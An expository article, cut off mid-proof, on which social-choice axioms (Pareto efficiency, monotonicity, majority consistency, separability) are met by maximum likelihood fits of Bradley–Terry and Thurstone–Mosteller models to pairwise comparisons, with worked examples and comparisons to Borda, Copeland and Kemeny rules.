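# Axioms for learning from pairwise comparisons, and which aggregation rules satisfy them

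## Comparison data, fitted utilities and win totals

Learning from pairwise comparisons means ranking or scoring several items using answers to questions of the form "is a better than b?". The psychologist Louis Thurstone published a statistical model for such answers in 1927. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published another in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and lists some later uses, including wine tasting, animal behaviour, journal citations, school assessment, college sports and, recently, the training of large language models. Pairwise comparisons are appealing partly because people usually find it easier to choose between two items than to put thirty in order.

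The answers are rarely consistent. People disagree, the same person answers differently on different days, and results can run in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. Any method therefore has to resolve conflicts in the data. Statisticians usually assume a probability model of how the answers arise and pick the scores that make the observed answers most probable. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, starts from axioms, which are conditions that a good method should meet.

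In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia combine the two approaches by asking which axioms the statistical method satisfies. They prove that in a large class of models, an alternative never ranks below one that it dominates in the data (Pareto efficiency), and an added win never hurts the alternative that won it (monotonicity). The same models sometimes contradict the majority even when its pairwise preferences form a consistent ranking, which violates pairwise majority consistency. They also violate separability, because when two datasets agree on how to rank a pair of alternatives, combining the datasets sometimes reverses that ranking.

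### The dataset and its graph

The things being compared, such as chess players, wines or answers from a chatbot, are called *alternatives*. A *dataset* gives, for every ordered pair of alternatives x and y, the number of times x beat y, written n(x, y). The number of comparisons between the two is m(x, y) = n(x, y) + n(y, x). Where draws can happen, a common convention credits each side with half a win. The dataset does not record who answered, when, or in what order. *Pooling* several people's answers means adding their counts.

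The small dataset below has *equal counts*, meaning that every pair has the same number of comparisons (ten).

| Pair | Result |
| --- | --- |
| a against b | 6 : 4 |
| a against c | 7 : 3 |
| b against c | 8 : 2 |

An alternative's *win total*, w(x), is the number of comparisons it won against all other alternatives, so w(a) = 6 + 7 = 13, w(b) = 4 + 8 = 12 and w(c) = 3 + 2 = 5.

The *comparison graph* of a dataset has a dot for each alternative and an arrow from x to y whenever x beat y at least once. The graph is *connected* if a path links every two dots, ignoring the direction of the arrows. It is *strongly connected* if one can get from any dot to any other by following the arrows. In the example, each pair has arrows both ways, so the graph is strongly connected. If c had lost all twenty of its comparisons, the graph would still be connected, but not strongly, because no arrow would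 lead out of c.

### From utilities to probabilities

A *random utility model* assigns each alternative x a number u(x), its *utility*, and derives from the utilities the probability of each result:

probability that x beats y = F(u(x) − u(y)).

F is a fixed function that turns a utility gap into a probability. The usual justification is that a person comparing x with y perceives each utility with some random error and reports whichever looks larger at that moment. F is then the distribution function of the difference between the two errors. Noothigattu and colleagues allow any F, whether or not it arises this way, that never decreases, tends to 0 for very negative gaps and to 1 for very large ones, and satisfies F(d) + F(−d) = 1. The last condition ensures that the probabilities of choosing x and choosing y add up to one, and it implies that F(0) = 1/2.

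Two choices of F dominate the literature. In the *Thurstone–Mosteller model* the errors are normal, and F is the standard normal distribution function Φ. In the *Bradley–Terry model* F is the logistic function, F(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)), which gives

probability that x beats y = e^(u(x)) / (e^(u(x)) + e^(u(y))).

Thurstone–Mosteller and Bradley–Terry both fit the random-error account. Thurstone–Mosteller suits an error that is an average of many small influences, since such averages tend to the normal distribution. An error that comes from the largest of many influences often follows the Gumbel distribution, and Gumbel errors lead to Bradley–Terry. Many other choices of F are possible. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) describes a family due to Hal Stern, in which two players score points at random, at rates set by their strengths, and the first to reach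 s points wins. With s = 1 this is exactly Bradley–Terry. As s grows, luck averages out and F approaches a step function, under which the stronger player always wins.

Hamilton and colleagues report that fitted Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models are usually very similar, so the choice between them rarely matters much in practice. The two can still rank the same data differently, as a later example shows.

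### Fitting the utilities

Suppose there are only two alternatives, and a beat b three times out of four. If p is the probability that a beats b, the probability of this record is proportional to p³(1 − p). Its logarithm is 3 ln p + ln(1 − p) plus a constant, and the slope, 3/p − 1/(1 − p), is zero at p = 3/4. The best-fitting model therefore matches the observed share, and its utility gap is the one that F maps to 3/4. This gap is ln 3, about 1.10, for Bradley–Terry and about 0.67 for Thurstone–Mosteller. The two gaps are on different scales, so comparing them is meaningless.

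With more alternatives the principle stays the same. The *log-likelihood* of a set of utilities u is

L(u) = Σ n(x, y) · ln F(u(x) − u(y)),

with the sum running over all ordered pairs. A *maximum likelihood estimate*, MLE for short, is a set of utilities that makes L as large as possible. (Machine learning has its own vocabulary for the Bradley–Terry case, where people speak of minimising the binary cross-entropy loss. It is the same calculation with the sign flipped.) Since L depends only on gaps, adding 5 to every utility changes nothing, so one fixes some reference alternative at 0 and measures the rest from there.

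Usually no set of utilities can match every observed share. In the example, a wins 60% against b, and b wins 80% against c. A Bradley–Terry model that matched both shares would need utility gaps of ln 1.5 and ln 4. The gap between a and c would then be ln 6, so a should beat c about 86% of the time, but its observed share is 70%. The MLE is a compromise among the three pairs. Noothigattu and colleagues show an exception: if an alternative has been compared with only one opponent, and each has won at least once, the fit reproduces that pair's observed share exactly. This holds however many other alternatives are in the dataset, because no other comparison involves that alternative.

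### When there is an estimate, and when there is only one

L need not have a maximum. If a beats b four times and never loses, the log-likelihood is 4 ln F(u(a) − u(b)), which keeps rising as u(a) rises, so no value of u(a) maximizes it. The same problem occurs in a larger dataset when an alternative is undefeated, or when a group of alternatives has beaten outsiders and never lost to one, since raising every utility in the group by the same amount increases the likelihood.

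Noothigattu and colleagues prove, for every strictly increasing and continuous F, that an MLE exists if and only if every connected component of the comparison graph is strongly connected. (A component is a maximal set of alternatives that the comparisons link to each other.) One half of the proof is the drift just described. If some component isn't strongly connected, it contains a group with arrows going out and none coming in, and raising the group's utilities by 1 always improves the fit. For the other half, suppose the utilities in a strongly connected component are spread very far apart. Then there is a wide gap between an upper set and a lower set of alternatives. Because the component is strongly connected, some alternative below the gap beat one above it at least once, and the model gives that result a probability near zero. Once the gap is wide enough, this single result lowers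 the likelihood so much that the model with all utilities equal fits better, however well the other results are fitted. The search for a maximum can therefore be limited to a closed, bounded region, where a continuous function always has one.

For Bradley–Terry, the condition is much older. Zermelo had it, and Lester Ford stated it without graphs in 1957: however one splits the alternatives into two groups, an alternative in the second group has beaten one in the first. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) states that this means the whole graph is strongly connected, and that the condition is necessary and sufficient for a unique estimate. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) notes the drawback that nobody can check the condition before the results are in. Whoever plans a study controls which pairs are compared,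 but not which alternative wins.

The planner can still make failure unlikely. It is enough that the graph is connected and that each compared pair has at least one win on both sides. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the chance of this from below, for n alternatives with at least L comparisons for each compared pair, by

1 − n(n − 1) · (κ/(1 + κ))^L,

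where κ is the ratio of the greatest strength e^(u(x)) to the smallest. With three alternatives and κ = 3, ten comparisons a pair guarantee only about a 66% chance, and twenty guarantee 98%. This is a cautious figure, since a dataset can be strongly connected with some pairs entirely one-sided.

A slight change to the definition can provide an answer for every dataset. One way is to subtract a small penalty for large utilities from the log-likelihood, which guarantees a unique maximum. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) instead accept any ranking that comes from utilities whose likelihood is arbitrarily close to its upper limit. An undefeated alternative then ranks first, as most people would expect.

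An MLE that exists need not be unique. Suppose there are four alternatives, and the only comparisons are between a and b and between c and d. If each alternative has won at least once, an MLE exists, but c and d can be moved up or down together without changing L, so the data don't determine whether c is better than a. Noothigattu and colleagues show that when F is *strictly log-concave*, meaning that ln F curves downward everywhere, the MLE, if it exists, is unique up to a common shift of all utilities exactly when the comparison graph is connected. If two sets of utilities that differed by more than a common shift both maximised L in a connected graph, the gap would differ in at least one compared pair, and because ln F curves downward, their average would have a higher L than either. The logistic and normal distribution functions are strictly log-concave, but that of the Cauchy distribution,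 which has very heavy tails, is not.

### In Bradley–Terry, expected wins equal actual wins

At a maximum the slope of L with respect to each utility is zero. For Bradley–Terry this condition takes an unusually simple form.

Consider one alternative a and one opponent x, and let d = u(a) − u(x). The part of L that concerns this pair is

n(a, x) · ln F(d) + n(x, a) · ln F(−d).

The logistic function has the property that its slope at d is F(d)(1 − F(d)). Hence ln F(d) has slope 1 − F(d), and ln F(−d) has slope −F(d). Raising a's utility therefore changes the pair's contribution at the rate

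n(a, x) · (1 − F(d)) − n(x, a) · F(d) = n(a, x) − m(a, x) · F(d).

Now add this up over all opponents and set the sum to zero:

w(a) = Σ m(a, x) · F(u(a) − u(x)).

The left side is the number of comparisons that a won, and the right side is the number that a would win on average, over the same schedule, if the fitted model were true. So a Bradley–Terry fit makes every alternative's expected wins equal to its actual wins.

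For the example, with c fixed at 0, the solution is u(a) ≈ 1.17 and u(b) ≈ 1.03.

| Pair | Observed wins | Expected wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a against b | 6 : 4 | 5.36 : 4.64 |
| a against c | 7 : 3 | 7.64 : 2.36 |
| b against c | 8 : 2 | 7.36 : 2.64 |

Every row is off by 0.64, but the totals are exact: 5.36 + 7.64 = 13 for a, 4.64 + 7.36 = 12 for b, and 2.36 + 2.64 = 5 for c.

Some authors have taken this property as a reason to use the model. Thomas Jech argued in 1983 that results alone could never justify the claim that a team should have won more games than it did. Hamilton and colleagues find the idea intuitive but caution that a finite record can be biased, which seems right. A team that won seven games out of ten may well have been lucky.

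### On equal-count data the order is the order of win totals

Suppose now that every pair has the same number m of comparisons, and that the MLE exists. For any number t let

S(t) = Σ F(t − u(x)),

with the sum running over *all* alternatives. If t is a's own utility, the sum contains one term in which a meets itself, worth F(0) = 1/2, and the remaining terms add up to a's expected wins divided by m. By the first-order condition those are a's actual wins divided by m. So

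S(u(a)) = w(a)/m + 1/2,

and the same holds for every other alternative. S is strictly increasing, because F is. Therefore u(a) > u(b) exactly when w(a) > w(b). On equal-count data one can get the Bradley–Terry ranking by counting wins, without fitting anything. The fitted utilities add information about the size of the gaps and none about the order.

The proof uses equal comparison counts only to give all alternatives the same function S. Without equal counts, the conclusion can fail, because an alternative compared twice as often as its rivals may have more wins and still be weaker.

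It also uses the logistic function in one place. That S increases is true for any strictly increasing F, so for every such model the order of utilities is the order of *expected* wins against the whole field. What Bradley–Terry adds is that expected and actual totals coincide. For a general F, the condition for a maximum is

Σ k(d) · [n(a, x) − m(a, x) · F(d)] = 0, with k(d) = F′(d) / (F(d)(1 − F(d))),

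where d is again the gap between a and x. The bracket is a's surplus of wins over x, compared with what the model predicts. The logistic function has k = 1 everywhere, so surpluses simply add up. For the normal distribution k is about 1.60 at a gap of 0 and about 1.92 at a gap of 1.23, and it keeps growing. In a Thurstone–Mosteller fit, an unexpected win in a lopsided pairing has more influence than one in a close pairing.

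That is enough to make the two models disagree. Suppose each pair is compared 100 times, and a beats b 40 times, a beats c 98 times and b beats c 80 times. The win totals are 138 for a, 140 for b and 22 for c, so Bradley–Terry ranks b first. Thurstone–Mosteller ranks a first. To see why, consider its best fit with a and b at the same utility. Together they beat c in 178 of 200 comparisons, so their utility exceeds c's by 1.23, the value at which Φ equals 89%. At this fit, a has 10 fewer wins against b than predicted (40 rather than 50) and 9 more against c (98 rather than 89). With equal weights, these differences sum to −10 + 9 = −1, which would move a below b. With the normal weights, the sum is −10 × 1.60 + 9 × 1.92, or about +1.3, which moves a above b. Because L is concave, the direction at this point determines the final order. The full fit puts a only slightly ahead, with utilities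 of about 1.236 for a, 1.219 for b and 0 for c.

Bradley–Terry is the only model of its type in which win totals contain all the information in the data about the utilities. Hamilton and colleagues present this result, which is due to Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber (1963). The argument considers a cycle of three results, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Reversing all three results leaves each win total unchanged, so a model in which only totals matter must give the cycle the same probability in both directions. Only Bradley–Terry's way of turning strengths into probabilities meets this condition for every three alternatives.

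### What a pooled fit computes when people disagree

Under the error interpretation, one person has fixed utilities but perceives them imprecisely. Datasets usually come from many people, who may not share common utilities. The model can still be fitted to their pooled answers, but it is then unclear what the fitted utilities mean.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, answer this question for Bradley–Terry. They let each answer depend on something missing from the data used in the fit, such as who gave it, and write p(a, b) for the resulting share of all answers that favour a over b. They define the *Borda count* of a as the sum of p(a, b) over all b, divided by the number of alternatives. They prove that the fitted utility of a exceeds that of b exactly when a's Borda count exceeds b's. The theorem assumes that pairs are uniformly random,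 that data are unlimited, and that each alternative can be given any utility. It assumes nothing about how people's opinions relate to each other. It holds for the reason given in the last section, since unlimited data on uniformly random pairs are in effect equal-count data, with shares in place of counts. It still holds with a penalty on the squares of the utilities, which only adds another increasing term to S.

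So a pooled fit has a definite meaning even when the model behind it is false for everybody, but it may not give the order of *average* utility, as one might have hoped. Siththaranjan and colleagues built an artificial case to show the difference. The alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everybody's utility for alternative a is a. From 0.8 upward, half the answers come from a utility of 2a and the other half from a utility of 0. The average utility is therefore a throughout, and the best alternatives on average are those near 1. However, an alternative just below 0.8 wins about 90% of its comparisons. One just above 0.8 wins 80% in the favourable half and, with ties split, 10% in the other half, for an average of 45%. The utilities they fitted to such data closely tracked the Borda count and differed from the average utility.

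Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on college admission. Most of its users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority would gain a great deal from it. Comparisons record which option each user prefers but not by how much, so the fit gives the grant information a low utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method using only such comparisons can always rank options correctly by average utility.

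### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

The Borda count comes from elections, where each voter submits a complete ranking and a candidate earns one point for every candidate placed below. A ranking is a bundle of pairwise comparisons, one for each pair, so these points are wins. The example dataset could have come from ten voters, of whom five ranked the alternatives a, b, c, two ranked them b, a, c, and one each chose b, c, a and c, a, b and c, b, a. Counting points gives 13, 12 and 5 again. The *Borda rule* ranks the alternatives by these totals: a, b, c. (Dividing by the number of comparisons or of alternatives, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, leaves the order alone.)

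The *Copeland rule* ranks alternatives by how many others they beat by majority, so a 6 : 4 victory counts the same as a 10 : 0 victory. In the example, a beats both rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so the ranking is again a, b, c.

The *Kemeny rule* scores each ranking by the number of comparisons it contradicts and returns the ranking with the lowest score, or all of them if several tie. The ranking a, b, c contradicts the 4 wins of b over a, the 3 of c over a and the 2 of c over b.

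| Ranking | Comparisons it contradicts |
| --- | --- |
| a, b, c | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 |
| b, a, c | 6 + 3 + 2 = 11 |
| a, c, b | 4 + 3 + 8 = 15 |
| b, c, a | 6 + 7 + 2 = 15 |
| c, a, b | 4 + 7 + 8 = 19 |
| c, b, a | 6 + 7 + 8 = 21 |

Three alternatives allow six rankings, which one can check by hand. Ten allow more than three and a half million.

All three rules return a, b, c, as do Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. The rules disagree if b wins all ten comparisons with c instead of eight. Then b has 14 wins to a's 13, and Borda and Bradley–Terry put b first. Copeland and Kemeny still return a, b, c, because a beats b six to four.

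### What an axiom is

Each of these is a *rule*, meaning that it takes a dataset and returns a ranking. For a fitted model, the ranking is the order of the estimated utilities. An *axiom* is a condition on how a rule's output must depend on the data, whatever process produced the data. Monotonicity, for instance, compares a rule's output on two datasets that are identical except that one has an extra win of a over b. It does not refer to errors, true utilities or the function F, so it applies to win counts as well as to maximum likelihood estimates.

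A rule satisfies an axiom only if the condition holds on every dataset the axiom covers. Showing this requires a proof, but a single counterexample is enough to refute it. The axiom's wording also has to account for datasets that have no estimate or several. Noothigattu and colleagues state monotonicity for datasets with a unique MLE, and their other three axioms require the specified order to hold in every MLE of the dataset.

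## Why a statistical estimator should be judged by axioms

Maximum likelihood estimation has a statistical justification, which is that the fitted utilities come close to the true ones if the model is true and there are enough data. It isn't obvious why anyone should also ask whether the fit follows majorities or responds sensibly to an added win. Noothigattu and colleagues give an argument that runs roughly as follows, though each step is open to objection. The statistical justification applies when the comparisons are noisy readings of a single set of utilities, and comparisons pooled from people who disagree are not. Researchers fit these models to such data anyway, so it matters how the fit behaves when the model is false. Axioms can test this, because they concern only the data and the resulting ranking.

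### Votes as noisy readings of a right answer

In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) distinguish two views of voting. In the first, voters' preferences are simply their own, and voting is meant to find a compromise. In the second, some candidates are better than others before anyone votes, and each vote is a noisy estimate of their quality. Conitzer and Sandholm find the second view especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

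It goes back to the marquis de Condorcet, who supposed in 1785 that a voter orders any two candidates correctly with a fixed probability p greater than 1/2. Suppose there are N comparisons in all and a ranking contradicts k of them. If that ranking is the correct one, the data have a probability proportional to

p^(N − k) · (1 − p)^k,

which falls as k rises. Whatever p is, the most probable ranking contradicts the fewest comparisons, so it is the Kemeny ranking. Condorcet solved the problem for two and three candidates, and Peyton Young solved it for any number two centuries later.

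Kemeny and Bradley–Terry are both maximum likelihood estimates, but in the earlier example where b won all ten comparisons with c, Kemeny put a first and Bradley–Terry put b first. Condorcet assumed that all pairs are equally easy to judge, so b's ten wins are evidence only that b is better than c. In a Bradley–Terry model they are also evidence that b is much better than c, which is enough to put b above a. That a method is a maximum likelihood estimate is little reason to use it unless its noise model is believable.

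Conitzer and Sandholm prove that *any* voting rule is the maximum likelihood estimate for some noise model, if voters' errors may depend on one another. The model only has to give probability zero to every set of votes on which the rule would get the outcome wrong. Requiring votes to be independent and have the same distribution excludes some rules, but the models behind the remaining ones can look contrived. The Borda rule picks the candidate most likely to be best if the chance that a voter puts the best candidate in a given position is proportional to 2 to the power of the points for that position. With three candidates, the best one comes first on 4/7 of ballots, second on 2/7 and last on 1/7. Multiplying over all voters gives a likelihood proportional to 2 to the power of a candidate's total points, so the candidate with the most points is the most likely to be best. Conitzer and Sandholm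 constructed this model to fit the rule, and showing that voters behave this way would take separate evidence.

### When people disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 answers favour a over b. This could happen because everybody leans towards a and gives that answer 60% of the time, or because 60 people firmly prefer a and 40 firmly prefer b. Asking everyone the same question again would distinguish the two cases, because about 48% of people would contradict themselves in the first and nobody would in the second. A dataset that doesn't record who gave each answer is not enough to tell them apart.

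In the second case, there is no shared utility to estimate from the answers. Even if a Bradley–Terry model describes each person perfectly, it may not describe their pooled answers. Suppose one person has utilities of 4, 2 and 0 for a, b and c, and another is indifferent among all three. If they contribute equally many answers on each pair, a wins 69% of the pooled comparisons with b, and b wins 69% of those with c. A Bradley–Terry model that matches these two shares predicts that a beats c 83% of the time, but a wins only 74% of their pooled comparisons.

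On data with equal comparison counts, Bradley–Terry gives the Borda order, so the fit still means something. But this argument defends the fit as a voting rule, and social choice theorists developed axioms to evaluate voting rules. The argument also doesn't cover Thurstone–Mosteller fits or uneven comparison counts. Ge and colleagues make a similar distinction. They associate likelihood methods with people who are estimating a common truth, and suggest that axioms may suit cases where people differ because of their values. Many real datasets probably contain both error and disagreement, in unknown proportions.

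### Why not use a better model?

One remedy for a false model is a more accurate one. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, try this for decisions about who should receive a kidney. In an earlier interview study, people often took shortcuts. Some considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, and others counted the features in favour of each patient. Cousins and colleagues therefore fit two-stage models, which first transform each feature, for example by applying a threshold, and then combine the results into a choice. These models predicted people's answers at least as accurately as earlier models did.

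Some axioms are conditions on a person's choices. One is that the order in which two options appear makes no difference. Another is that the probabilities of choosing x over y and y over z determine the probability of choosing x over z. Researchers can check whether people meet these conditions. Monotonicity and Pareto efficiency, by contrast, are conditions on the estimator.

A better model also needs more data about each person. Cousins and colleagues learn a separate model for each individual because people's shortcuts differ too much for one model to fit everybody. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) point out in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this is hopeless when answers are anonymous and each person may have given only one. Pooling answers is attractive partly because it needs so little data from each participant, so simple models fitted to pooled answers are likely to remain common.

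### What researchers learned from ranked ballots

In *A Statistical Decision-Theoretic Framework for Social Choice*, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014) proposed designing voting rules with statistical methods and then evaluating them by the standards of social choice and computer science. They used two noise models for complete rankings. In the *Mallows model*, there is a correct ranking, and the probability of a ballot is multiplied by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, for every pair that the ballot orders wrongly. Their version of Condorcet's model is similar, except that the truth may contain a cycle. For each model, they studied the rule that elects the candidate most likely to be truly best.

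Both rules are monotonic and treat all voters alike and all candidates alike. Neither meets the *Condorcet criterion* for every φ. This criterion requires a candidate who beats every other by majority to be the sole winner. Both also fail a version of separability for winners, which requires that when two groups of voters share some winners, the combined group elects exactly those winners. The Kemeny rule fails this condition too, though it meets the Condorcet criterion.

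Xia (2016), in *Bayesian Estimators As Voting Rules*, worked out exactly when the Mallows-based rule meets the Condorcet criterion. With m candidates, the condition is

φ + φ² + … + φ^(m − 1) ≤ 1.

For three candidates, φ can be at most about 0.62. The rule therefore always elects the majority winner if its designer assumes fairly accurate voters, but sometimes fails to if the designer assumes noisier ones. Xia also proved that no estimator in this framework meets the stricter criterion that whenever some candidates lose to nobody, exactly those candidates must win.

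These results don't carry over to utilities fitted to pairwise comparisons. Ranked ballots compare every pair of alternatives equally often, which pairwise datasets need not do. Xia also assumes throughout that the truth is one of finitely many orderings, whereas utilities vary continuously. This changes the proofs. In the Mallows model, reversing one pair on a ballot in favour of a over b raises the likelihood of every ranking with a above b by the same factor, relative to all other rankings, so monotonicity follows almost immediately. In a random utility model, one extra win can change the best-fitting utilities of all alternatives.

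Conitzer and Sandholm show that if a ranking is the most likely one for each of two independent sets of votes, it is also the most likely for the merged set, because the likelihoods multiply. The same argument works for fitted utilities only if both datasets give the same utilities. Two fits can both put a above b but have different utilities, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a fit to the merged data will also put a above b. Noothigattu and colleagues found cases where it does not, which violates separability.

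### One pooled model or one model per person

The choice between pooling people's answers and fitting a separate model to each person has come up in practice. In a kidney exchange, patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors, and an algorithm decides who is matched with whom. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) wanted such an algorithm to reflect people's views on who should get priority. As Noothigattu and colleagues describe the study, online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pairs of medical profiles and chose which patient should receive the kidney. The researchers fitted one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, and the algorithm used the resulting ranking of profiles to help prioritise patients.

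Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, took the other approach for a nonprofit that transports donated food. Stakeholders repeatedly chose which of two recipient organisations should get an incoming donation. The researchers fitted a separate Thurstone–Mosteller model to each stakeholder's answers, used the model to predict how that person would rank the possible recipients, and combined the predicted rankings with the Borda rule. *WeBuildAI* reports that participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs.

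The designs weight people differently. In a pooled fit, someone who answers 500 questions contributes ten times as many comparisons as someone who answers 50, whereas in a Borda vote between models each person has one ballot. But separate models are each fitted to less data, so they make more errors. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy* (Kahng, Lee and colleagues, 2019) examines how much these errors matter, assuming that each predicted ranking is a noisy copy of the person's true one, following the Mallows model. Under this assumption, the errors are unlikely to swap two alternatives in the final result if their Borda scores under the true rankings are sufficiently different.

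In the kidney design, the fit does all the aggregation, so all four axioms concern how it treats the respondents. Pareto efficiency protects preferences that everybody shares, and pairwise majority consistency protects those of majorities. Separability matters if, say, two hospitals collect answers independently and later merge them. Under monotonicity, choosing one patient over another cannot lower the chosen patient's place in the ranking.

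In the food design, the Borda vote already guarantees unanimity. If every model ranks a above b, a earns more points than b from every person and so finishes higher. The axioms for the fit therefore concern how well each model represents its owner. Monotonicity ensures that a person's answers move their model in the intended direction. Pairwise majority consistency would ensure that if a person's answers mostly agree with a ranking, their model produces that ranking. The voting rule determines whether the final decision respects a majority of people, and Borda sometimes overrides that majority.

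Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that their positive results may justify pooling in cases like the food study, since pooling could improve accuracy. This seems reasonable as far as Pareto efficiency and monotonicity go, but a stakeholder could still object to having less influence than a colleague who had more time to answer questions.

### Worst cases, frequencies and welfare losses

A rule fails an axiom if there is even one counterexample, so failures may be common or very rare. Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often they occur by drawing random datasets with three alternatives. When the majorities formed a ranking, the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller fits contradicted it about one time in six. Thurstone–Mosteller violated separability on only about 1.5% of pairs of datasets. These rates are for uniformly random data and could be much higher or lower in a real application.

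Axioms also don't measure how much people lose when a rule chooses badly. Gölz and colleagues measure this by *distortion*. In their model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every alternative and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Every utility gap is multiplied by a constant β, so a larger β means more reliable answers. A rule's distortion is the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all populations and with unlimited data. If the distortion is 2, the rule's choice yields half of the achievable average utility in the worst case.

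Take β = 5 and two alternatives. For 30% of people a is worth 1 and b is worth 0, and for the other 70% a is worth 0 and b is worth 0.2. The average utility is 0.30 for a and 0.14 for b. The minority almost always chooses a, while the majority chooses b 73% of the time, so b wins about 51% of all comparisons. Borda, Copeland, Kemeny and the fitted models all rank b first, although a is worth more than twice as much on average. If the majority is larger and its preference weaker, the ratio can approach 2.53. Gölz and colleagues prove that when each person answers only one question, every rule has a distortion of at least

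(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.53 for β = 5.

For large β, this bound is close to β/2. The *maximal lotteries* rule attains it by choosing at random, with probabilities such that no alternative beats the random choice by a positive margin on average. Borda's distortion is at least about β, or roughly twice the bound. The difference grows in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on rewards fitted to pooled comparisons. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its starting point, and under this restriction the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially in β.

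Distortion is therefore a serious rival to axioms, but it is a worst-case measure too. Unlike axioms, it requires putting everyone's utilities on a common scale and accepting a model of how each person answers. Axioms are also used in proofs about distortion. For the case where each person answers several questions, Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound for rules that meet a relaxed form of the *Condorcet loser criterion*, under which an alternative that loses to every other by majority should not win.

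### One person with several priorities

Fitting a separate model to each person removes disagreement between people, but one person's values may also conflict. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) considers a person who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare their mother or a thousand strangers. The person wants to protect family and also to save as many people as possible, and may have no settled way to weigh these conflicting wishes. A forced answer may then be arbitrary, but the dataset still records it as an ordinary win for the chosen option.

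Other priorities concern the whole set of decisions. For example, someone may want an automated system not to harm protected groups disproportionately. The right choice in one case then depends on what the system does in the others, so the person can't express this priority by choosing between two options in a single case. Flanigan and Si prove that the strongest priorities of this kind can't be detected in such comparisons. They also show that Bradley–Terry and similar models correspond to the special case where priorities apply to each decision separately and any inner conflict is random noise.

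This weakens the statistical justification even for one person's answers, which is another reason to ask how a fit behaves when its model is false. It also limits what axioms can achieve, since they take the win counts as given. A rule could satisfy every axiom and still miss a priority that the questions gave people no way to express. Changing the questions is therefore part of the remedy. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences accurately.

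## Pareto efficiency: respecting an alternative that dominates another

In economics, Pareto efficiency is a minimal requirement on collective decisions. If everybody prefers a to b, the collective ranking should put a above b. A dataset of pairwise comparisons doesn't record who prefers what, so the axiom has to replace "everybody prefers a to b" with a condition on win counts.

### A definition that asks too much

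Noothigattu and colleagues reject the condition that a's utility must be at least as high as b's whenever a has beaten b and never lost to it. In their example, a beat b 100 times, b beat c once, c beat a once, and there were no other comparisons. The condition then requires u(a) ≥ u(b) ≥ u(c) ≥ u(a), so all three utilities must be equal. But a model with equal utilities predicts that a beats b with probability 1/2, even though a won all 100 of their comparisons.

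The Bradley–Terry fit follows from the rule that expected wins equal actual wins. Since c won one of its two comparisons, F(u(c) − u(a)) + F(u(c) − u(b)) = 1, which puts c exactly midway between a and b. If g is the distance from c to each of them, a's 100 wins give

100 · F(2g) + F(g) = 100.

Substituting z = e^g gives z³ − 99z − 100 = 0, and the positive solution is z ≈ 10.42. So a is 2 ln z ≈ 4.69 above b, with c in the middle. This fit contradicts both single comparisons, but its log-likelihood is about −5.8, compared with −70.7 for equal utilities.

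Trouble can also arise when every pair is compared equally often. Suppose each pair among the alternatives a, b, x and y is compared ten times. Alternative a wins every comparison with b, b wins every comparison with x and y, and x and y win every comparison with a. The comparisons between x and y split evenly. The win totals are 20 for b, 15 each for x and y, and 10 for a, so Bradley–Terry ranks b first and a last. That seems right even though a always beat b, because b did so much better against x and y.

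### Domination in the win counts

The definition that Noothigattu and colleagues adopt therefore includes the results against third alternatives. In their sense, a *dominates* b if

n(a, b) > n(b, a),

and, for every other alternative x,

n(a, x) > n(b, x) and n(x, a) < n(x, b).

Alternative a dominates b if a won more of the comparisons between them and, against every third alternative, has more wins and fewer losses than b. Pareto efficiency then requires u(a) ≥ u(b) in every MLE.

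Suppose each person answers according to their own random utility model, and the models unanimously assign a higher utility to a than to b. The models can otherwise differ, including in the function F. Each person is then more likely to choose a than b when comparing the two, and more likely to choose a over x than b over x. If each person compares all pairs equally often, the expected counts satisfy the definition. With enough answers, the actual counts also satisfy it with high probability, and adding up people's counts preserves the inequalities.

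Dominance can take many comparisons to appear in a dataset. If one person's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a, b and x, then a dominates b in only about 42% of datasets with ten comparisons per pair, and in over 90% with a hundred per pair. Every further alternative adds conditions that can fail by chance. Dominance in a pooled dataset depends on the totals, so many people giving a few answers each can also provide enough comparisons.

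### Exchanging the two utilities

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood estimation satisfies this axiom whenever F is strictly increasing. Suppose a dominates b, but some MLE has u(a) < u(b). Exchange the two utilities and leave all others alone. Comparisons that involve neither a nor b contribute the same as before. With g = u(b) − u(a) > 0, the comparisons between a and b change the log-likelihood by

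(n(a, b) − n(b, a)) · (ln F(g) − ln F(−g)).

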